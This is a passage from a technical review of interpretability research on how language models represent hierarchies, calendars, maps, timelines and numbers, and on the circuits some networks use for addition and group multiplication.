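Waves were eigenvectors on the ring of sensors because all positions on it are equivalent. Here the splits are eigenvectors because swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that the order holds generally if every word above the bottom level has the same number of children, and M is positive and falls with distance. The first eigenvector then has the same sign everywhere, and among the leading splits, those higher in the tree have eigenvalues at least as large as those lower down.

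They tested this on trees of 15 words from across WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the top few eigenvectors the theory predicts with the corresponding space from real word vectors. They had good reason to compare whole spaces, because the third and fourth eigenvectors in the example have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them would do equally well. Both word2vec embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the theory much better than vectors shuffled among the words did. The match, unlike the right angles, also held without whitening.

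The co-occurrence account predicts which words each component separates and in what order. This is more specific than predicting a right angle between a parent and the step to its child, which is a single number that even nonsense categories produce if the child's words are a subset of the parent's. The co-occurrence prediction fails on shuffled vectors. The account also predicts the same structure in word2vec, which has no layers that could process categories.

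Nava and Wyart then built embeddings from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' test to them. Even with separate 70% samples, the steps were nearly perpendicular to the parent vectors. The co-occurrence model therefore passes the control that shuffled unembeddings fail. To explain the right angles, we need only assume that words with related meanings appear near each other more often and that the language model's vectors reflect this, not that any part of the model is dedicated to hierarchies.

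The theorem holds for any data in which similarity falls with distance in a regular tree, so the coarse-to-fine order is evidence about the statistics of text more than about Gemma. Extending the result from word2vec to Gemma is an empirical step, because no one has derived what a transformer's training should produce here. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful for function "but is not driven by it", which goes further than their evidence. They show that co-occurrence can produce the pattern, but they do not rule out other influences on Gemma's training or test whether the model uses the pattern.

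The answer would have to come from earlier layers, where a model could build up "animal" and the step to "mammal" separately. Park and colleagues' whitening applies only to the final layer, and their method covers only concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example the method cannot handle, Babe Ruth as a baseball player. The paper extends the search to intermediate layers and finds that a linear map can predict a broader concept's vector from a narrower concept's vector. As with a linear probe, successful prediction does not show that the model uses the information.

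## Circles, timelines and maps in language models

Language models arrange the months in a circle, the years along a curve and cities roughly as they lie on a map. The co-occurrence matrix that accounts for the geometry of animals and plants also accounts for much of this structure, which researchers first took as evidence that the models had formed calendars and maps of the world. However, some models do compute with these shapes.

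### The case for calendars and maps

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for concepts that occupy a plane instead of a single direction. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In both models, the days of the week appeared in order around one circle and the months around another. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how poorly a set of separate one-dimensional features would describe them, and the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th.

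In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map. They fed the names of almost 40,000 places to Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of each name. On places outside the training set, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. The R² was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted the death years of historical figures with an R² of about 0.84.

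Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce such a map even if the model represents only which country each place is in. If every country has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, the probe can add these directions together, each weighted by its country's latitude. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels. To check, they left each country out of the training data in turn and tested the probe on the places in it. For each place, their error measure is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Chance would give 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left out countries and from 0.26 to 0.43 when they left out boroughs of New York, but hardly at all when they left out centuries of historical figures. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but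 at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models represent location itself, because a model could still have features for regions that cross borders.

Much simpler systems also contain some geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that probes can read coordinates from older word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. It also reports that many ordinary words' similarity to place names correlates with the places' latitude or longitude, at up to 0.45, although none of these words names a coordinate.

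### Word vectors as eigenvectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from counts of which words appear near each other. They start from an earlier result about word2vec, which reads through text, pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes other vectors apart. This training approximately minimises

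‖WWᵀ − M‖²

where each row of W is one word's vector and M is the normalised co-occurrence matrix that Nava and Wyart used for hierarchies. For two words that meet twice as often as chance predicts, the entry is 0.67, close to the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69.

Since WWᵀ is the Gram matrix of the word vectors, training word2vec in effect fits their inner products to the entries of M. If each vector has d coordinates, the closest fit uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate for each eigenvector is the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

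In English Wikipedia, the matrix entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. The part of the matrix that covers months is therefore nearly circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines, as they were for sensors on a ring. The sine and cosine with the lowest frequency have the most variance and place the months on a circle. The next component completes two cycles in a year, which bends the circle into a saddle.

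Karkada and colleagues also predict how strong each wave should be. The excess co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Let the year run from −1 to 1, and let the excess at interval Δ be e^(−Δ/σ), added up over the same interval in earlier and later years. For many evenly spaced dates, the wave with n cycles then has an amplitude proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), where kₙ = πn

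If σ is 0.5, the excess shrinks by a factor of e every three months, and the two-cycle and three-cycle waves are 56% and 39% as high as the one-cycle waves. For fast waves, the variance falls as 1/n², as it did for the components of a random walk. The researchers estimated σ from the text, not the embeddings, so they predicted the relative amplitudes rather than fitting them. When they treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 vectors traced the predicted curves.

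### Timelines and the probes that read them

Years lie on an open line, where whole numbers of cycles no longer fit. The amplitude formula stays the same, but the wavenumbers change. For odd n they satisfy

kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σkₙ)

and a similar equation holds for even n. If σ is half the length of the timeline, the first component completes 0.65 of a cycle and the second 1.05. Plotting one against the other gives an open loop. Later components add faster, smaller waves, so in three or more dimensions the curve has ripples. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow these curves closely, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the years around them do not co-occur in the usual way.

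A linear probe can read the date from such a curve because waves add up to a straight line. On the interval from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The nth term accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x, so a probe with access to the first ten sine waves can reach an R² of 0.94. An open timeline is even easier to probe. In the example above, where σ is half the timeline's length, the first component alone gives an R² of 0.95. We should therefore expect accurate date probes from any model whose vectors reflect these co-occurrences, even if it has no separate mechanism for keeping time.

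Karkada and colleagues built a matrix for the 48 contiguous US states in which each entry depended only on the distance between two states. Its top eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, much like the gradients in the genetic maps. The leading components from Wikipedia word vectors, the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and the language model Gemma 2 2B look similar. This comparison is mostly visual, and slow gradients come first for almost any smooth pattern on a map, so it supports the theory less than the results for months and years do. The researchers also had to skip Gemma 2 2B's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

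The proofs cover only word2vec-like models. They allow M to have negative eigenvalues, and the matrix from Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. But the researchers predicted the curves with a simpler version of the theory that assumes no eigenvalues are negative. Their predictions therefore match the relative heights of the waves well but usually not their absolute size. The theory also leaves out context. The word vector for "May" sits off the circle because "may" is also a verb, but in Gemma a prompt about months moves it onto the circle, layer by layer.

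### Removing the months from the matrix

If the circle came only from months that appear together, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the actual change was milder. The researchers set the probability of every pair of months to its chance value, which turned all 144 entries of the months' part of M to zero, and left the months' co-occurrences with other words unchanged.

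The circle survived. With vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still appeared in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the entries that the researchers had erased. (They left out May when they computed the components.)

Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". If N words depend on the time of year, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while the erased block stays at twelve by twelve. The word vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they cannot reproduce every entry of the matrix. They capture the strong seasonal pattern, which fills in the missing entries.

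A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers built vectors from a small matrix of the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased, and recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost. This control shows that other words help only if they carry information about the season.

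The circle of months thus reflects a regularity found in much of the vocabulary. People write about different things in different seasons, so counts of neighbouring words are enough to produce a coherent and correct calendar. Gurnee and Tegmark framed their question as a choice between superficial statistics and a coherent representation of the world, but that contrast is too sharp for the calendar, where such statistics can produce a coherent representation.

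### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry group here is a set of rearrangements that leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. For shifts around a ring, the matrix's eigenvectors are waves. For any other group, the eigenvectors come from its irreducible representations, the smallest sets of patterns that the rearrangements turn only into combinations of one another.

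One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. A chord can be transposed to another key, or inverted, which turns a major chord into a minor one and vice versa. If these operations left the matrix unchanged, certain groups of its entries would be equal. Storan and colleagues replaced the entries in each group with their average, and the result still captured 82% of the variation in the matrix. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory then predicts that the leading plane will arrange the chords in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The predicted positions matched the chord vectors with an average cosine of 0.98.

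The evidence from astronomy is more mixed. Earlier researchers had found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart to sines and cosines. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the simplest harmonics matched the activations with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. For vectors from four astronomy books, the figures were 0.55 and 0.22. But Storan and colleagues had picked those four out of 24 books because their co-occurrences already correlated with positions in the sky, so the match is partly a result of that selection. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such correlation. Storan and colleagues suggest that the language model was trained on far more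 stargazing guides, which is plausible but untested.

### Whether models use the circle

GPT-2 has circles for days and months but cannot do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 day questions and 10 of 144 month questions, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right.

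For the two models that could do the task, the researchers took the activations at the token for the starting day or month and fitted a plane in which they formed a circle, using only the first five principal components. They then moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation, and usually more effectively than patching all five components. In Mistral, they also tried points inside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. These models therefore do use the plane to get the day or month.

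Knowing where a model reads its input does not show how it adds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers, rather than turning the circle by, for example, two days to get from Monday to Wednesday. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to output February. Patching in the other direction often made it output 14. The model combines its inputs at the final token in layer 18, but no circle of answers can reliably be read there until layers 22 to 25. The circle represents the question and later the answer. The next section describes the number code in which the model does the addition.

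The shape can still matter for behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Feucht et al., 2026) reports that moving an activation along the curve on which a concept lies changes a model's output in a natural sequence, while moving it in a straight line gives unnatural outputs. But a straight line takes the activation through regions where the model's activations rarely fall, so the unnatural outputs don't prove that the model computes with the curve.

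There is less evidence that models use their maps and timelines. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 whose weights resembled their probes' directions. Fixing one such time neuron at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Setting one space neuron to zero worsened the model's predictions most in passages about climate types, while zeroing another worsened them most in sentences that ended with "Europe". These examples suggest that the model uses some of the information, but they are far from showing that it uses the information as a map.

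### Counting characters to break a line

The best evidence that a model computes with such a curve comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the current line, how many fit on a line, and how long the next word is.

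Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisted curve, and six principal components capture 95% of its variance. The researchers attribute the curve's ripples to the same algebra as before. If nearby counts have similar vectors and distant counts have unrelated ones, the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the lowest-frequency waves. Fourier waves describe the curve nearly as well as its own principal components do, so its shape alone is not evidence of a mechanism.

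The evidence is how the model uses the curve. At each newline token, the model represents the width of the line just ended on a second curve. Attention heads compute attention scores from inner products between transformed activations, and certain heads transform the two curves so that each character count aligns with a slightly larger line width. These heads attend strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head cannot do alone. Later in the model, the representations of the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that do not.

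Interventions support this account. Ablating the subspace that holds the count had a large effect only when the next token was a newline, and ablating a random subspace of the same size did not show this pattern. In one prompt with a 42-character line, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. The details of the shape may matter less than the whole subspace. In a similar experiment, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that ablating only the directions of an idealised helix had little effect within the normal range, though errors grew as lines became wider.

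Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to find a way to disrupt the model's newline predictions that the shape of the curve would not have suggested. Some of the heads that look back to the previous newline also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of the next one. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols and delimiters.

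The waves have a generic origin, but they also make it possible to compare count and width. Moving every point along the curve by ε rotates each sine and cosine pair of frequency k by the angle kε, so a single matrix can shift all the counts at once. Most other curves with as many bends do not allow this. GPT-2's circle of months allows the same kind of shift, yet GPT-2 fails when asked which month comes four months after January. The origin of a shape therefore does not show whether a model uses it.

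## Periodic number features and circuits for addition

Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers. Its number vectors, like those of other language models, contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Several research groups took these waves as a sign of learned arithmetic. Some models do use them to add, but the same waves also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

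### Waves in number embeddings

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has a single token for each number from 0 to 520. They took the values of each embedding dimension across these numbers, in numerical order, and applied a Fourier transform. The strongest fast waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Smoothness cannot explain these, because values that change smoothly from one number to the next produce mainly slow waves.

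A few such waves can together pick out a number. A wave of period 2 that peaks at 108 peaks at every even number, and one of period 10 that peaks at 108 peaks at every number ending in 8. A wave with a long period has a broad peak around 108. The sum of these waves is highest at 108.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% right. The scores it gave to possible answers were sums of waves like these. The researchers then filtered out either the slow or the fast waves from the output of the attention layers, the MLPs or both:

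| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. When slow waves were removed from the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When fast waves were removed from attention, it was off by less than 6.

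Pretrained embeddings also made addition easier to learn. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from random weights. With fixed pretrained embeddings, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. The embeddings therefore contain something useful for addition, but this experiment does not show that the spikes are the useful part.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for each number as a "generalized helix", a combination of a straight line and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test it in one of the models, GPT-J, they patched the activation for the first number into a run with a different first number and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. The full activation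 raised it by 8.3. A helix, which has nine coordinates, raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for nine principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success. But the helix does not completely describe how the model represents numbers, since principal components did better when the task was to divide by 5 and round down, to multiply by 1.5 or to solve a simple equation.

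The waves also affect the model's answers outside explicit sums. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read them from Llama's activations on addition prompts, then used the probes to write a different number into the activations on questions about months and other cycles. The model's answers shifted towards the new number. Since they had trained the probes only on addition, this is good evidence that the model uses the same number code in both tasks.

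### Spikes without a model

In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 study of GPT-2 XL, tested how informative the spikes are. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers of many sizes, recurrent language models, and GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. The spikes appeared even when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with its frequency in the training text.

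A likely reason is that people favour round numbers. If a sequence indexed from 0 to 999 is 1 at every multiple of 10 and 0 everywhere else, its Fourier transform has equally tall spikes at periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Rounding to the nearest ten is therefore enough to produce a spike at period 2, without any code for odd and even numbers.

Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For division by 2, the remainder shows whether the number is odd or even, and for division by 10 it is the last digit. They measured success by Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They trained several networks of broadly similar size on the same 10 billion tokens of text:

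| Source of the vectors | Spikes | Kappa, odd or even | Kappa, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |

A kappa of 85 for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes did no better than guessing.

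Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen. Write each number n as 10m + r, where r is its last digit, so that 47 has m = 4 and r = 7. Now give every number from 0 to 999 an embedding with a single entry:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, then 47 is at 35.12, 57 is at 35.15 and 48 is at 40.12. Numbers ending in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a probe can read the last digit perfectly.

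If B is 31 instead, 47 moves to 159, 48 to 164 and 57 to 190. Numbers that end in 7 range from 35 to 3,104, with numbers that end in other digits mixed among them. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so it classifies no more than 10.9% of the numbers correctly.

The total power at period 10 and its harmonics (5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2) is nevertheless the same in both cases. It depends only on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, and raising B shifts all ten averages equally. The variance between the averages is 206 in both cases, while the variance within each group rises from 0.75 to about 800,000. A Fourier spectrum therefore shows how far apart the groups are but not how widely the numbers in each group are scattered, and a probe depends on both.

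Total power at a period does not guarantee a visible spike. When B is 31, period 10 has about 2.6 times the power of neighbouring frequencies, but when B is 50, the embedding is 5n, an ordinary number line with no spike. The LSTM is therefore better evidence than the theorem that real spikes can be uninformative. Its embeddings vary greatly within each group, and this variation obscures the periodic signal. Adding residual connections like those in transformers raised kappa to 85 for whether a number is odd or even and 39 for its last digit.

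In the most direct test of where the spikes come from, called "Unigram Replace", Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same spikes as one trained on the original, but probes could read remainders from it no better than chance. Readable remainders depend on context: when the researchers kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, kappa for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. When they kept the text but prevented the model from relating any number to another, kappa fell to 45.

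The earlier findings about addition still stand. Fu and colleagues also probed eight pretrained models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, and obtained a kappa of at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The pretrained embeddings in the 2024 experiment therefore had remainders that a probe could read as well as spikes, and the remainders are the more likely reason the embeddings helped. Consistent with this, a model trained on ordinary text later learned addition faster than one trained on the Unigram Replace text. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders, because training on random numbers could have harmed other parts of the model too.

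Training on arithmetic alone can also produce these periods. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of six-digit numbers, a probe could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but it could read none in base 16. The results also depended on how numbers were split into tokens. With three digits per token, the model had to compute each part of the answer modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after division by 1,000. With six-digit tokens, most sums did not require this, and the model learned neither spikes nor readable remainders.

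### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of periodic number codes. The spectrum was only the start of its evidence, so Fu and colleagues' criticism that it inferred too much from spectra is weak in this case. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, modulo 113.

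The embeddings consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies. Waves alone would not be surprising, since the numbers lie on a ring and the task looks the same from every position on it. Nanda and colleagues went further and proposed an algorithm for what the network does with them. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention layer and MLP combine them with two identities from trigonometry:

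cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The output weights then give each possible answer c a score of

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the correct answer. One frequency is not enough in practice, because some wrong answers score almost as well. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5, an answer off by 8 would score 1.4, and one off by 1 would score −2.0.

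The researchers looked for each step in the weights and activations. The matrix that turns MLP activations into scores is very close to rank 10, with a sine and a cosine direction for each of five frequencies. The functions cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) account for 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely follow products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

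Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network. The loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to the correct answer, changed as follows:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
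| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing the proposed mechanism made the network perform worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing nearly everything else improved the network's performance slightly.

The account also revealed something new about grokking, the long delay between the network memorising its training examples and answering new ones correctly. Measuring how well the five frequencies worked on their own showed that the circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data. Performance on new examples improved sharply only after about 9,400, when the network lost its memorised answers.

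### Clock and pizza

Networks can also use the same circles for a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two main methods. They call one the "clock" because it adds angles. Nanda and colleagues had already described this method. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

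In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, lies at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle gives the answer, since both 15 and 195 degrees become 30.

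The two methods need different operations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that adding vectors is linear, but adding angles requires the network to multiply entries of one embedding by entries of the other, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. It uses them in the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which doubles the angle.

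The pizza method has a weakness that makes it possible to tell the two apart. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In general, the pizza score for an answer c is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the output of a transformer whose attention was fixed at a constant value. When they kept one circle at a time, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula 99%. With a single circle, accuracy also dropped to zero for certain distances between a and b. The full network avoids these failures by using several circles, which fail on different pairs. A standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on distance in this way.

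The researchers then varied the strength of attention between these two cases and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock. Both kinds of network answer every question correctly, and both have almost perfectly circular embeddings. In other runs, the embeddings lay along lines or more complex curves. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did.

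The pizza network had three extra circles that contributed little to its accuracy, although they were suited to the input pairs that its main circles handled badly. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for the extra circles alone. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and later went unused. If so, they are byproducts in the finished network.

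Researchers still disagree about how fundamental the difference between the clock and pizza algorithms is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm for both. This proposal can be compatible with treating them as distinct, since networks may implement the same abstract algorithm with different operations.

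This matters for Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim that language models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, they found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Patching supports this division into stages. At some layers, a helix for a + b fits the last token's activation better than 27 principal components do.

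A model that adds correctly must represent a + b somewhere, whatever method it uses. If it encodes all numbers in the same periodic code, the sum will form a helix too. Pizza networks also start with circles for a and b and end with a circle for a + b. The clock algorithm differs from them in multiplying sines and cosines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate this multiplication in the model. Their results are strong evidence for the number code and for where the addition happens, but weak evidence for how the model adds.

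### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A mechanism that describes a network correctly should make the network's behaviour easier to predict. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test by using a proposed mechanism to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The mechanism has content if the proof takes less work than trying every input and still guarantees high accuracy.

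Two proofs about a network's accuracy are always available, and neither requires understanding the network. One tries every input and gives the exact accuracy. The other takes no work but guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%. An explanation that only redescribes the network would not help to find a better proof.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers with one attention head and no MLP to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it. To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers had to allow for everything it left out, which they did by assuming that the omitted parts always took the worst possible values.

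| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check each path through the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Similar length, with a cruder limit on the leftovers | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. However, much of this reduction comes from the architecture, because any network of this kind splits algebraically into a few separate paths, whether or not it has learned anything. To show that a learned mechanism shortens the proof, one should therefore compare its proof with the shortest proof that uses the architecture alone, as well as with brute force.

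The last row shows the main difficulty. Small leftovers that look like noise do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all combine in the worst possible way. Over several components, this can reduce the guarantee to almost nothing even if the explanation is largely right.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test can be applied to explanations found by any method. The test also reveals steps that an explanation skips. Nanda and colleagues had shown what the MLP in their modular addition network computes, but not how its ReLU neurons compute it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for pizza networks. The neurons together perform numerical integration, approximating an integral by a sum, and this doubles the angle of the midpoint. Knowing this let the researchers put an upper limit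 on the MLP's error without trying every input.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can always be undone. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, and the numbers from 1 to 112 form one under multiplication modulo 113. Networks learn the multiplication too, but for some time their embeddings seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less orderly algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the wrong choice of Fourier transform.

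Arithmetic modulo 7 is a smaller case that shows why. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, we can add the exponents and get 3⁵, or 5. If we order the nonzero numbers by exponent instead of size, multiplication becomes addition modulo 6. When we order the network's numbers in the same way, its embeddings again consist of a few waves. They had looked disordered because the analysis ordered the numbers by size, which obscured a real mechanism rather than producing a false one.

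The main dispute was about a harder group, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output their combination. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a generalisation of the clock. One can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combination, just as rotations combine in modular addition. Each neuron used entries from only one such family of matrices, and the paper concluded that the network multiplies matrices.

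Stander and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and network design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron responds almost identically to all rearrangements within certain blocks, called cosets. In this account, a typical neuron tests one fact about the result, such as whether object 2 ends up in place 4.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both observations were correct but incomplete. The weights contain a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, 25 in all. The neuron for object 2 and place 4 is inactive whenever the combined rearrangement moves object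 2 to place 4. When the neuron is active, the correct answer does not include that move, and the neuron's output weights lower the scores of all the answers that do.

Both earlier findings follow from this circuit. Each neuron uses a single family of matrices and responds the same way to all inputs that have the same effect on its vector. The circuit also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one family of four-by-four matrices far more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the common family and 10 for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

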